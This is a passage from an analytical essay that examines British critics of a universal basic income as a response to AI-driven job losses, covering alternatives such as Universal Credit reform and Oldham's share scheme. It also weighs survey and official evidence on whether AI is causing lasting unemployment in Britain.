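The police analogy does work for extra needs. A wheelchair user may have costs that a healthy person of the same age doesn't, and taxing Rishi Sunak more doesn't address that. If a UBI replaced all benefits, she could easily end up worse off. If the government kept disability benefits, as Guy Standing and many other supporters want, she would be fine, but officials would still have to assess her. Booth argued in 2018 that keeping such benefits would eliminate what he saw as a UBI's main advantage, its simplicity.

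That goes a bit too far. A government could keep assessments for disability while dropping them for unemployment, and millions of people would deal with fewer officials. The objection works well against free-market supporters of a UBI, who promise to abolish the old system, but poorly against supporters of a payment on top of disability benefits, who never promised to end every assessment.

The podcast summary gives no reason why a UBI would be irreversible, but Davies suggested one in 2019. He thought politicians would find it impossible to reduce the payment, so a generous UBI would tend to crowd out other public spending. Every adult would receive the payment and would notice a cut.

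"Impossible" may overstate this. Plenty of people would pay more in tax for a UBI than they received from it, and they would gain if a government abolished the payment and the tax together. A more cautious government could freeze the payment and let inflation shrink it. But withdrawing a payment around which people had planned their rent and working hours would still be hard, and that risk is a particular problem when a government introduces the payment because of a forecast. Ioana Marinescu saw uncertainty about AI as a reason to have a payment that reaches everybody, but it is also a reason to avoid a permanent commitment that would look foolish if few people lost their jobs. Booth thought it "imprudent" to build a whole social security system around labour market changes that nobody could predict.

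These objections mostly would not apply to a temporary fund for displaced workers, which could end on a fixed date and leave disability benefits in place. If Stockwood meant something like that by "some sort of" UBI, the podcast speakers were criticising a different policy.

### Mending Universal Credit instead

Niemietz calls a UBI a "dead end" and would rather simplify the existing benefits system and improve its work incentives. He sees Universal Credit as a step in that direction. People with different politics share his preference for a better-targeted safety net. In *Is Universal Basic Income a good idea?*, a debate published by Varoufakis (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu called for a stronger safety net and a fairer society but still considered a UBI "a flawed idea".

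Withdrawing benefits more slowly gives people who already receive them a better reason to work more, but it weakens that incentive for some people who earn more. The woman in the earlier example would get £100 a week with no earnings and lose 55p of it for each pound she earned, so her benefit would run out at about £182. If the government reduced the loss to 40p, she would keep 60p of each extra pound instead of 45p, but her benefit would last until she earned £250. The government would have to pay people further up the income scale, and those earning between £182 and £250 would start losing benefit with every pay rise. Each further reduction would bring more people into the system, and a reduction to zero would mean paying everyone. Niemietz can reasonably want to stop well short of that, but his reform moves some way towards the policy he rejects.

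Davies was also much less positive about Universal Credit. He wrote that its introduction had been rocky, and that the consensus was that it had not solved the old system's problems and might have made them worse. The government estimated that some people on means-tested top-ups kept 20p or less of each extra pound they earned. Davies was writing in 2019, so he was not assessing the benefit as it now works, but his account suggests that repairing the system could take longer than a sudden wave of redundancies would allow.

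More importantly, Niemietz proposes nothing specifically for displaced workers and doesn't mention retraining. Simpler forms might help the redundant paralegal to claim, and better incentives might help her once she found part-time work. But neither would get her any money if her partner earned too much.

Booth's proposal would do slightly more for the paralegal. He would assess tax and benefits by household, with a tax-free allowance that depended on who lived in the household. Households below the allowance would receive a top-up and those above it would pay tax. If the allowance for a couple were twice the existing personal allowance of £12,570, the paralegal's partner could use her share when she lost her job. At the 20 per cent basic rate of tax, this would save the couple about £2,500 a year. That is roughly half what she would get from a UBI set at the basic rate of Universal Credit,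 and it would go to the partner who still had a salary.

### Earlier disagreement at the institute

The institute's writers have not always been this hostile. In July 2017 the IEA's *Is the basic income a good idea?* featured Davies, then its head of education, and Kate Andrews, then its news editor. They agreed that a basic income could be a viable alternative to Britain's complex welfare system, but also discussed its downsides. In February 2018 Bourne suggested on the institute's blog that a UBI could be worth having if it allowed governments to cut regulations. Booth's case against followed in May. In October the blog ran *Debate*, in which Ramanauskas, then an analyst at the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, made the case in favour without being fully convinced by it.

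Davies's 2019 paper is the most thorough of these pieces. He traced the idea to Thomas Paine in 1797 and noted that interest in a guaranteed income tends to return when technology is changing employment and people have lost faith in the existing welfare system, as in the 1930s and the 1980s. By that account, a remark like Stockwood's was likely around this time.

He also compared five British proposals, which offered working-age adults between £48 and £89 a week. A low payment, he argued, isn't enough to live on and leaves most means-tested benefits in place, so it adds an expensive layer to an already complicated system. A payment high enough to live on costs more than he thought the country could support. This is a better argument than Niemietz's list of rich recipients, because taxing the money back from Dyson doesn't make a small payment larger. It is also a problem for supporters who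 want a UBI to cushion the loss of a professional salary.

Davies thought that a full UBI would probably become possible only after automation had transformed the economy. But he saw no clear alternative from free-marketeers and told sceptics they needed to produce reforms of their own, "however radical". Niemietz's promise to build on Universal Credit is a fairly modest answer to that.

In a June 2023 post for the IEA, Jamie Whyte called a proposed trial in England, which would give people £38,400 over two years, "a pointless trial of a bad idea". He complained that participants would get the income without the tax rises needed to pay for it, according to the IEA's *UBI*. By January 2026, Ibrahim, Frost and Niemietz still acknowledged a free-market case for a UBI in theory, but dismissed it as a political fantasy.

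### Frost's "wards of the state"

Niemietz says nothing about a UBI making people dependent on the state. Readers could easily think he does, because the newsletter containing his article also includes the opening of one by Frost, under the headline "This infantilising Government is turning us all into wards of the state". The email's subtitle, "why is the state so big?", adds to the impression that the two pieces make one argument.

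The IEA's *David Frost* describes Frost as Boris Johnson's chief Brexit negotiator and a Daily Telegraph writer. In the extract in the IEA's *Universal Basic Income?*, he accuses the Labour government of believing it knows better than people themselves how they should spend their money and live. He blames this belief for the growth of public spending and state power. His examples are regrouping police forces, reorganising local government and constantly making small changes that complicate life. The extract doesn't mention Stockwood, AI or a UBI.

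It isn't obvious how Frost's complaint would apply to a UBI. A UBI would greatly increase public spending, which he dislikes, but it would also let people spend the money as they chose, without an official checking whether they had applied for enough jobs.

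## Commentators who feared dependence on the state or on the owners of AI

Frost's article about "wards of the state" didn't mention a UBI, but other commentators argued that a UBI would make people dependent. One of them, Gavin Oldham, founder of the finance broadcaster Share Radio, was answering Stockwood directly. In a Share Radio commentary in the week of 2 February 2026, he wrote that a UBI "heralds an era of still more welfare subservience". He shared Stockwood's worry about a small elite owning the technology, but he wanted everyone to own shares in technology companies instead of receiving money from the state.

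### Oldham's reply to Stockwood

Like Niemietz, Oldham made Stockwood sound more certain than he was. He wrote that Stockwood had "already made clear his view" that a UBI could be the solution to the mass unemployment Sadiq Khan had warned about.

Oldham had held his own view for years. In November 2023, after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he called "mass subservience to government handouts" a horrendous prospect in a commentary for Share Radio (2023). In late 2025, after voters in Hamburg rejected a proposed basic income trial, he told Share Radio's audience that a UBI was little more than "compensated slavery in return for inactivity". That is a poor description of a UBI, because recipients keep the payment if they take a job and don't have to obey anyone to get it.

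He argued more convincingly in the same piece that people need to pursue achievement and progress, and will despair if only the rich and powerful can. But this is an argument about losing work. A redundant paralegal has already lost her career when the first payment arrives, and going without the money won't make it easier for her to achieve things.

Oldham also objected to Stockwood's earlier suggestion of a windfall levy, a special tax on unusually high profits. He asked why technology companies should submit to a British levy when they create most of their wealth outside Britain. One reason is that they want to sell in Britain. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2 per cent tax on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, wherever the companies are based. But a tax like that can't reach the much larger gains that shareholders in California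 make from customers elsewhere, so Oldham is probably right that one country would struggle to fund a UBI this way.

He overstated his case when he added that no tax applies globally. At a conference that Oldham's charity helped to organise in May 2026, the economist Matthew Agarwala cited Pillar Two as evidence that countries can coordinate. Pillar Two is an international agreement on a minimum rate of tax for large multinational companies. SHARE Conference's *Inter-generational Rebalancing* (2026) summarises his talk. Such agreements are also fragile, since the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American-owned groups from parts of Pillar Two.

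### Stock for Data and Creativity

Oldham's alternative is a scheme called "Stock for Data and Creativity". Technology companies would issue new shares every year to the people whose data and creative work they use. The recipients would get dividends and would gain if the share price rose.

He was comparing a rival policy with his own proposal, in which he has a stake. In a commentary for Share Radio (2025), he explained that The Share Centre, an investment business he set up in 1990, had made possible two charities, a research project in Cambridge and Share Radio itself. One of the charities, Share Alliance, is developing the scheme. He had earlier founded Barclays' stockbroking business, according to Henley Business School's *Gavin Oldham OBE*. The Share Centre became part of Aberdeen, a larger investment company, in 2022, so his interest looks more like a lifelong belief in share ownership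 than a plan to make money.

Oldham wants the shares to go to everyone because nobody can trace who contributed what. For example, a retired teacher's old blog posts may have helped to train a chatbot she has never used. If only the chatbot's users received shares, she would get nothing. He would still vary the amounts by age, giving more to young adults because he thinks AI harms their job prospects most.

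The people modelling the scheme have not settled on who should receive shares. Greeff (2026), in *Input & Output*, presented results from the consultancy Capital Economics, which modelled ten technology companies and 21 countries up to 2050. Her main version gives shares only to active users, and an alternative gives them to all adults. Each year the companies would hand over shares worth 2 per cent of their market value. The modellers also tried a fixed sum per user, but the total exceeded the value of some companies, including the language-learning app Duolingo.

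In the model, the scheme would raise the incomes of Americans aged 18 to 25 by 20 per cent in 2050, compared with 9 per cent for those over 45. Greeff credits this to giving younger people more shares, but part of the gap would exist anyway because young people earn less. The same $2,000 is 10 per cent of a $20,000 income but only 5 per cent of a $40,000 one. It is also unclear how heavily the model weighted the shares towards the young. According to the slide with this result, the model allocated 80 per cent of the value by age and shared the rest equally, but the conference summary reverses these proportions.

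Recipients would have to keep their shares for a minimum period. Greeff contrasts this with the privatisations of the 1980s, when many people bought shares in state companies and quickly sold them. Neither her slides nor Oldham's reply to Stockwood gives the length of this period.

Much else about the scheme was unfinished. Greeff's open questions included whether the shares would carry votes, which country would go first and which company might try it. Oldham added the problem of verifying people's identities around the world. Meta, which owns Facebook, had shown some interest, but in July 2026 Oldham was still only hoping to explore a pilot using India's digital payments system. By then, in a commentary for Share Radio (2026), he was describing the scheme as an "alternative, or supplement" to a UBI, a big change from February, when he had offered it as a way to avoid one.

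### Whether shares avoid the objections to cash

Greeff puts the combined value of the five largest American technology companies at more than $12 trillion and says that over three billion people supply them with data. A 2 per cent stake would be worth $240 billion, or about $80 (£60) for each of those people. A UBI at the existing basic rate of Universal Credit would pay roughly £4,800 a year. The shares could be worth far more in 25 years if the companies keep growing, but a displaced worker needs money as soon as she loses her job.

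The holding period makes this worse. While it lasts, she can't sell the shares to pay her rent, and at a dividend of 1 per cent, her $80 of shares brings in 80 cents a year. Without a holding period, many people short of money would sell immediately, and richer investors would end up with the shares again. The scheme can help people through a crisis or keep ownership widely spread, but doing both would be hard.

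It is also unclear whether unearned income from shares would motivate people more than unearned income from the state. Oldham believes that ownership creates responsibility, and research that the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand described at the same conference offers some support for this. People who owned assets at 23 were more likely to be in full-time work over the following decade, even after researchers allowed for income, social class and personality. But people who save at 23 may differ in other ways from people who don't. Oldham's slides, *Starter capital accounts & incentivised learning*, also include what he calls the Carnegie conjecture, that inheriting too much money can undermine people's drive to achieve. Inherited money usually consists of assets, so if the conjecture is right, a large gift of shares could have the effect he fears from a UBI.

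The scheme also doesn't escape his objection to a levy, because new shares dilute the old ones. If a company increased its number of shares by 2 per cent every year, an investor who owned 10 per cent of it today would own about 6 per cent after 25 years. For existing shareholders, including British pension funds, this is much like a tax paid in shares. Britain can tax sales in Britain, but it can't easily order a Californian company to issue shares to people in Britain. Oldham proposes international regulation, though he had pointed out how hard it is to get countries to agree even on climate change. He thinks companies would welcome engaged shareholders, but companies already get the data without giving away shares.

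Shares have an advantage over cash from the state, because a government would have to confiscate property to take them away. They would also tend to be worth more if AI companies took a larger part of the economy, which is when displaced workers would most need them.

However, a government could stop new shares from being issued. Britain's coalition government did something similar in 2011, when it closed the Child Trust Fund to new children but kept existing accounts. The fund had given children money to invest until they turned 18. Le Grand thought it was easier to close because the recipients couldn't yet see the benefit. Oldham blamed its universality, and wrote in his slides on a replacement that "Universality is neither affordable nor appropriate". He can defend universal shares by arguing that companies would provide them instead of taxpayers. But he also counted about 276,000 accounts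 that young adults could have claimed and hadn't, which is a bad sign for a scheme with billions of owners.

### The "dystopian" label

No article from 2026 appears to have called Stockwood's remarks dystopian. The word comes from older criticism of UBI, most prominently Mullan's *The dystopian truth about a universal basic income*, published in the online magazine Spiked in June 2023. That article uses the word only in its headline.

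Phil Mullan criticised the small English trial that Jamie Whyte also attacked that month for the IEA. He thought the trial's supporters had turned a dislike of some jobs into a dislike of work in general. In his view, they wanted people to be able to choose whether to work, when they could have campaigned for better jobs. He argued that earlier generations did duller and harder work, but believed in its dignity and fought to keep it. He said a UBI would make it normal to aim lower and would "shackle us permanently to the state".

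As evidence of growing dependence, Mullan cites official figures for people below retirement age in households that receive more in benefits than they pay in tax. Their share rose from 30 per cent in the late 1970s to 43 per cent in 2019. However, official statistics of this type count state schooling and NHS treatment as benefits. A couple who both work and have three children at school can easily fall into this group, but few people would say they had given up on work.

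Mullan was optimistic about automation. Machines had replaced tens of millions of jobs since the Industrial Revolution while the workforce grew, and he thought the real danger was that companies would adopt new technology too slowly. But he admitted there was "no guarantee" the old pattern would return. This matters for his argument about aspiration, because telling people to aim for good jobs helps only if the jobs exist. He wanted the government to ensure there were enough jobs with a liveable income, which would leave workers relying on the state in another way.

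A Big Issue column, which also appears to predate Stockwood's remarks, makes a similar complaint in a more cheerful tone. It compares a UBI to George Orwell's *1984*, with everyone "tied to the government teat". The columnist had read only part of the novel and admits that the argument may be full of holes. Its main weakness is probably that the state in *1984* watches people constantly, whereas a UBI gives a government less reason to watch them than existing benefits do.

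In these arguments, "dependence" can mean relying on officials who decide whether people qualify, on voters who could elect a government that cuts the payment, or on the companies whose profits pay for it. A UBI affects each kind of dependence differently.

### Dependence on officials and voters

Supporters can fairly reply that more people would receive money from the state under a UBI, but officials would have much less power over each of them. Universal Credit's checks and duties give officials a lot of power over the paralegal, who can lose money by missing an appointment. Under a UBI, officials would need to know little more than who she was and where she lived. State pensioners already live like this to some extent, and hardly anyone calls them subservient.

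The economist Maximilian Kasy had made a more general version of this argument in July 2025. Kasy (2025) wrote that "coercion, surveillance, or conditionality" do not improve the lives of people on benefits, and that only giving them more options can. A defender of conditions could reply that they exist partly to reassure taxpayers, or that a push towards work helps people who would otherwise drift. Those are reasons to accept some official control over claimants, but they don't support the claim that a payment without such control makes claimants more subservient.

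Mullan also accused UBI's supporters of assuming that people are helpless. A 2022 post on a University of Bath blog, *Basic Income: The Foundation Stone of a Citizen Future*, states the opposite assumption, that everyone can and wants to contribute and that poverty stops them. UBI also has roots among people who distrusted the state. Nettle (2018), in *Getting your head around the Universal Basic Income*, quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted a small income for all "whether they work or not" to combine the advantages of anarchism and socialism. Mullan preferred decent welfare only for people "in real need", which requires officials to decide who qualifies.

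Dependence on voters is harder to dismiss. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Joanna Bryson (2025), who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggested a cynical reason why some technology enthusiasts like the policy: if supporting everyone becomes too expensive, "you can just cut off the spigot". She was writing ten months before Stockwood's interview. Her fear is almost the opposite of the one raised on the IEA podcast, that no government could ever withdraw a UBI.

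The record of British benefits partly supports the podcast's side. At the SHARE Conference, David Willetts of the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, said that changes to social security since 2010 had left households below pension age about £1,400 a year worse off by 2024–25, while pensioners were more than £900 better off on average. The state pension goes to nearly everyone over a certain age without a means test, whereas most working-age benefits are means-tested. Pensioners also vote in large numbers, and the public tends to think they deserve support, so this comparison can't show that universality protected them. But it suggests that recipients can defend a large and visible regular payment, which the children with trust funds could not do.

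Every voter would receive a UBI, but those left worse off overall might still back a party that promised to shrink it. Someone who had given up a career because they could rely on the payment would be very vulnerable financially if that party won. This is a reason to offer retraining alongside any payment, as Stockwood suggested.

### Dependence on the owners of AI

Other critics think that a UBI would leave too much power with companies. IBTimes UK's *UBI Can't Stop an AI Power Grab, Critics Say* makes this objection. The page has a 2025 copyright line and doesn't mention Stockwood, so it probably came before his remarks. The article draws on the journalist Eduardo Porter, who argued in The Guardian that an economy without work would need heavy taxes on the owners of the robots. Porter thought it "ridiculous" to rely on a consumption tax, as the American politician Andrew Yang had proposed,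 once people no longer had wages to spend.

Porter also quoted the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who feared that most people would "depend precariously on the decisions of those in control" of the technology. Workers have bargaining power because employers need their labour. A hospital that underpays its nurses risks losing them, and if they strike it has to negotiate. If machines did the nursing, the hospital would not need to listen to nurses. Bryson similarly described employment as a form of security, because employers come to depend on the people they pay. A UBI replaces the wage, but its recipients have no work to withhold.

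The anthropologist Jason Hickel drew a more radical conclusion in posts on 8 December 2026, which responded to supporters of a basic income in general and didn't mention Stockwood. Hickel (2026) argued that AI is the product of all humanity's published work, yet people would let capitalists own it and accept "crumbs" in return. Hickel wants workers to own AI collectively and manage it democratically. Oldham starts from nearly the same premise, that the public's creativity built these companies, but concludes that individuals should hold shares in them.

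This objection is a strong argument that a UBI is not enough, but a weaker argument against having one. If AI did nearly all the work, people without a UBI would have just as little bargaining power and less money. While employers still need most workers, a UBI would increase workers' bargaining power, because someone with a guaranteed income can more easily refuse a bad job or go on strike. Stockwood was talking about certain industries disappearing and their workers retraining for others, a situation in which workers would still have most of that power.

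Eve Nicholson raised the problem of corporate power again later in 2026, in the City AM article *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. She was answering Elon Musk, who had called a universal income the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Nicholson objected to "relying on tech CEOs for a replacement welfare state". She argued that citizens would become passive beneficiaries of a system in which they no longer took part, and that the only way to afford the payments would be to hand welfare to "unelected corporations".

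Nicholson's worry makes most sense as a warning that a government that relied on a few AI companies for much of its revenue might hesitate to regulate them, especially if they threatened to move. But taxing companies doesn't give them control of what the tax pays for. Britain, for example, taxes tobacco companies without letting them run hospitals.

Agarwala estimated that Britain taxes labour at about 35 per cent and the returns to capital and algorithms at about 19 per cent. As AI replaces workers, the government would collect less from wages and have to rely more on the companies that own the machines. This would happen even without a UBI, because the government would still have to pay for pensions and schools.

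Technology leaders are also less united behind a UBI than the objection implies. Nicholson reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2026 that he believed in it less than he once had. In August the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a British counterpart to OpenAI's public wealth fund, in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Such funds would give the public a stake in AI, but Oldham distrusts them because they give governments more control. Hickel's collective ownership would face the same difficulty, since workers would depend on whoever managed the AI on their behalf.

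## Whether AI is causing lasting job losses in Britain

Fears about depending on the owners of AI are most serious if machines end up doing most of the work. Niemietz and other sceptics of a UBI think AI will instead move jobs between industries, with a few bad years for some workers but no lasting fall in employment. People who expect technological unemployment think employers will permanently need fewer workers, because AI will be able to do the new jobs too.

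The two predictions can't be told apart at first, because in both some companies stop hiring and some people lose their jobs. They differ on whether displaced workers later find comparable work. ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the current wave of AI adoption, came out in November 2022, so researchers have had only four years to study what happens to these workers.

### Morgan Stanley's 8 per cent

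On 26 January 2026, three days before Stockwood's remarks spread, Bloomberg reported that AI had caused net job losses of 8 per cent at British companies over the previous 12 months. The figure came from a survey by the investment bank Morgan Stanley and was twice the average for all the countries surveyed, according to Insurance Journal's version of the report (2026).

Morgan Stanley surveyed executives at companies that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries: consumer staples and retail, real estate, transport, health-care equipment, and cars. *AI's Impact Accelerates* (2026) counts 935 executives and does not list Britain among the countries surveyed, but the bank's podcast *AI at Work* does. If the five countries were equally represented, fewer than 200 of the executives answered for British companies.

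The 8 per cent is the net share of jobs lost at those companies. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a “license to reduce headcount”* reports that the British companies lost 23 per cent of their jobs, including posts they left unfilled, and hired new staff equal to 15 per cent. A company that started the year with 1,000 staff would have lost 230 posts, hired 150 people and finished with 920.

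It would be a mistake to apply the survey's 8 per cent fall to the whole country. Britain has about 30 million employees on company payrolls, so a fall that size would mean 2.4 million fewer. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* cites official figures from April that show an actual fall of 74,000 over the year. The survey left out most industries and every company that had not yet adopted AI. It also couldn't count jobs at new companies, or at rivals that hired people the others let go. Stephen Byrd, who runs the bank's research on long-term themes, said the results probably represented "the worst-case scenario for workforce impact".

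The executives also had to decide which job cuts were due to AI. ITPro cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which thought companies were blaming AI for ordinary restructuring.

The comparison between countries is more informative than the 8 per cent figure alone. German and Australian companies lost 24 per cent of their jobs, slightly more than British ones, but their new hires came to 20 per cent. Britain therefore did worse than those two countries entirely because its companies hired less. American companies reported almost the same productivity gains from AI as British ones but ended up with 2 per cent more jobs. Since companies in all these countries can buy much the same AI, something about Britain probably explains a good part of the gap. Bloomberg mentioned large rises in the minimum wage and in national insurance, a tax that employers pay on wages.

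Morgan Stanley ran a second survey in spring 2026, covering banking, software, computer hardware, semiconductors and professional services. British companies reported a net job loss of 6 per cent, against an average of 5 per cent, according to Pound Sterling Live. This is a little surprising if AI was the main cause of the earlier losses, because AI can do far more of the work in a software company than in a supermarket. The bank described the changes as "workforce reshaping", with companies retraining some staff and cutting others.

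Surveys that don't select companies for their use of AI find smaller effects. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), based on 603 responses from American finance executives in late 2025, finds little evidence that AI had reduced employment or that the executives expected it to soon. By May, results from the same research project were slightly more pessimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the 734 executives surveyed expected, on balance, small declines in employment in the near term.

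### The government's assessment

Two days after Bloomberg's report, the UK government published a review of the evidence, *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). It found that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but that nobody had established whether AI was the cause.

An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or assist with many of its tasks. The review includes an International Monetary Fund estimate that around 70 per cent of British workers are in exposed occupations, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States. AI seems more likely to help than replace roughly half of the exposed workers, for example because a mistake in their jobs would be serious enough that people want a human in charge.

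The consultancy McKinsey found that British job adverts fell by 38 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. The second figure is a rough measure of the weak economy's effect on hiring in general. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to AI, or to anything else that hurts exposed occupations more than others.

Higher interest rates are a plausible explanation for the fall in hiring. Central banks began raising rates in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates particularly hurt finance, technology and professional services, which employ many of the workers most exposed to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University, whose work the review describes, thought higher rates might explain the fall better than AI did. It examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing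 no faster than during earlier technological changes.

Measures of exposure also don't show whether a firm has adopted AI. According to the review, only about one in five British companies use AI or plan to. A bookkeeper counts as highly exposed even at a firm that has never bought any AI. If that firm stops hiring, the cause must be something other than its own adoption of AI, perhaps a customer switching to software.

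Two other studies in the review are relevant to whether the losses will last. Researchers at King's College London found that occupations more exposed to AI had fewer job adverts from about seven months after ChatGPT's release. The effect grew at first, but adverts returned to their original levels after around 20 months. In Denmark, researchers linked workers' use of AI to records of their pay and hours, and found no measurable effect even among people who used it every day. The Danish study is the better test because it measures adoption directly. Both studies cover weaker AI than companies can buy in December 2026, so they are better evidence of what had happened by 2025 than of what will happen next.

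### Bourne's scepticism and the Anthropic study

Ryan Bourne, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, suggested in 2018 that a UBI might be worth having in exchange for less regulation. By April 2026 he was more dismissive. Writing in *Debatable* in response to Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income", not to Stockwood, Bourne (2026) accepted that AI was displacing some tasks and "squashing entry-level hiring" in some industries. But he thought it fruitless to debate an unaffordable benefit to solve "a labor-market apocalypse we haven’t yet seen".

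His theoretical argument is that people will keep a comparative advantage in some tasks however good AI becomes. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can review 100 contracts or conduct 10 client interviews, while a paralegal can do one of either. The AI is better at both, but each interview it conducts means 10 contracts it doesn't review, while each interview the paralegal conducts means only one. A law firm with a limited amount of AI should therefore use it for contracts and leave the interviews to the paralegal.

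This shows that she will have useful work, but not that it will pay enough to live on. If an hour of AI costs the firm £200, an AI interview costs £20, and she can charge up to about £20 for hers. If the price of AI falls to £5 an hour, an AI interview costs 50p, and the firm won't pay her more than that unless clients prefer talking to a person. Bourne's argument is then reassuring only as long as AI remains scarce or she can do something it can't.

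He cites a March 2026 study by Anthropic as evidence. The company has an interest in how people see AI, but its chief executive has warned about job losses, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. The researchers took existing ratings of which tasks AI could in theory speed up and checked which of those tasks people were using Claude, the company's AI, to do at work. They gave more weight to tasks that Claude did on its own. Use lagged behind ability. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33 per cent.

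The researchers then compared unemployment in the quarter of American workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30 per cent whose jobs had no exposure. The gap between the groups barely changed after late 2022, although it should have widened if AI were destroying office jobs. They estimated that their method could detect a change of about one percentage point. It would therefore have detected a white-collar recession in which unemployment among exposed workers doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, but it could have missed a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent.

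The survey behind the study assigns unemployed people to the occupation they last worked in, so its unemployment figures for each occupation could also have missed graduates who had never had a job. The researchers therefore looked separately at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In exposed occupations, the rate was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. There was no such drop for older workers.

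Bourne reports both findings fairly, but his summary is less favourable to UBI than the study, because a slowdown in graduate hiring could be either the early stage of a larger displacement of workers or a temporary change in recruitment.

### British jobs in late 2026

Britain's overall employment figures have improved slightly since Stockwood spoke. Unemployment was 4.9 per cent over the winter and still 4.9 per cent in the Institute for Employment Studies' *Labour Market Statistics, September 2026* (2026). It then fell to 4.6 per cent for July to September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026). Vigar's *Labour Market Briefing* (2026), written for the Learning and Work Institute, reported that the share of working-age people in a job had risen to 75.4 per cent, from 75.1 per cent a year earlier.

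Vacancies, however, fell to 690,000 in August to October, the lowest since 2014 apart from the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). The number of employees on payrolls also fell by 111,000 in the year to August, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in *Labour market overview, UK* (2026). The number of people in work rose even as payrolls fell, perhaps partly because the employment rate comes from a survey that includes self-employed people, while the payroll count comes from tax records. The ONS has warned that changes to the survey make short-term movements less certain, so the fall in unemployment deserves some caution.

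Companies are mostly keeping the workers they have and hiring fewer new ones. This doesn't resemble mass unemployment, but it is much harder on people who don't yet have a job than on those who do.

Those people are often young, which helps to explain the high youth unemployment that Hutchinson cited. In late November, Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) put the number of 16- to 24-year-olds outside work, education and training at 959,000. That was fewer than in the previous quarter, but Vigar notes that the total had not exceeded about a million since 2013.

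AI is a poor explanation for much of this. Hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job, had lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Waiters and bartenders are among the workers least exposed to AI, but increases in the minimum wage and national insurance make them in particular more expensive to employ. Hospitality alone accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, according to the UK Government review.

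AI is a better explanation for job losses among young office workers. The same review reports that the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024. An American study of payroll records found that employment among early-career workers fell by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment in less exposed ones held steady or grew. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It found that unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 27 had risen most in exposed occupations, but the pattern weakened under the bank's own measure of which jobs AI could automate.

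A school leaver who can't get work in a pub and a graduate who can't get work as an analyst may appear in the same youth unemployment figure for different reasons. AI has probably made it harder for the graduate to find work but has probably had little effect on the school leaver, except that more graduates may now be applying for pub jobs.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

Lord Londesborough, an independent member of the House of Lords, told ministers on 13 April that AI was becoming "a rather convenient punchbag" for rising unemployment. He blamed low growth, poor productivity, and costs and taxes on jobs, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, had already repeated that it was unclear why hiring had fallen.

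These causes should affect jobs in different ways. Higher taxes on employment hurt low-paid work most, because they make up a bigger share of the cost of employing a waiter than a lawyer. Weak growth reduces sales and jobs together. If AI is replacing workers, the affected companies should produce as much as before with fewer people. High interest rates are the hardest to separate from AI, since they affect similar industries, but hiring in those industries should recover when rates fall. That test may have to wait, because traders were betting in November on a rate rise in December, according to Young (2026), in *Wage growth slows to 3.5 per cent as unemployment falls again*.

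The latest fall in vacancies looks more like the effect of labour costs than of AI. It came mainly from smaller companies, which told the ONS that higher labour costs might be holding them back. Morgan Stanley's first survey found the opposite pattern for AI, with 4 per cent more jobs at companies with fewer than 50 staff and the largest net losses at companies with 501 to 1,000.

The best evidence would come from following similar companies over several years, some of which adopt AI and some of which don't. For example, two accountancy firms in Leeds face the same taxes and interest rates, so if only the one that buys AI stops taking on trainees, AI becomes a much more likely explanation. This comparison could still mislead, because a firm already in trouble might buy AI to cut staff.

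The causes also work together. Justin Moy, who runs a mortgage company in Chelmsford, told Bloomberg that the rising cost of staff was pushing smaller businesses towards AI and outsourcing. Suppose a firm would have kept its receptionist if either national insurance had stayed the same or the software hadn't existed. Both caused her to lose her job, and there is no correct way to divide the blame between them. Cutting the tax might save her job for a year or two, but if the software keeps getting cheaper, the firm will eventually replace her anyway.

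### Whether past technologies are a guide

Morgan Stanley's economists looked at five waves of innovation in the United States, from the Industrial Revolution to the internet. Each displaced workers but ended with more people employed. Farming's share of American jobs fell from about 75 per cent in the early nineteenth century to about 20 per cent by 1940. Administrative jobs roughly tripled between 1910 and 1950.

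That second figure offers limited reassurance, because tractors and looms couldn't do office work. Ratings in the Anthropic study suggest that AI could in theory speed up 90 per cent of tasks in office and administrative occupations, while cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and lifeguards showed no meaningful exposure. AI might therefore take over new kinds of office job before many people had trained for them.

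AI's abilities are also still growing quickly. The UK Government review reported in January that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own in fields such as coding was doubling roughly every seven months. In a test on professional tasks that took experts an average of seven hours, the best model's work matched or beat the experts' in nearly half of cases. Models have improved a good deal since, and agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

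The test used clearly specified, self-contained tasks, and real jobs are messier, so an AI that can do the tasks may not be able to take over the job. Morgan Stanley gives the example of law, where many people expected AI to eliminate junior lawyers' jobs. Firms now use it widely for drafting and research but still hire junior associates in large numbers, because people have to interpret, negotiate and check. Firms should continue to need junior lawyers as long as AI remains worse than they are at those things, or clients insist on a human.

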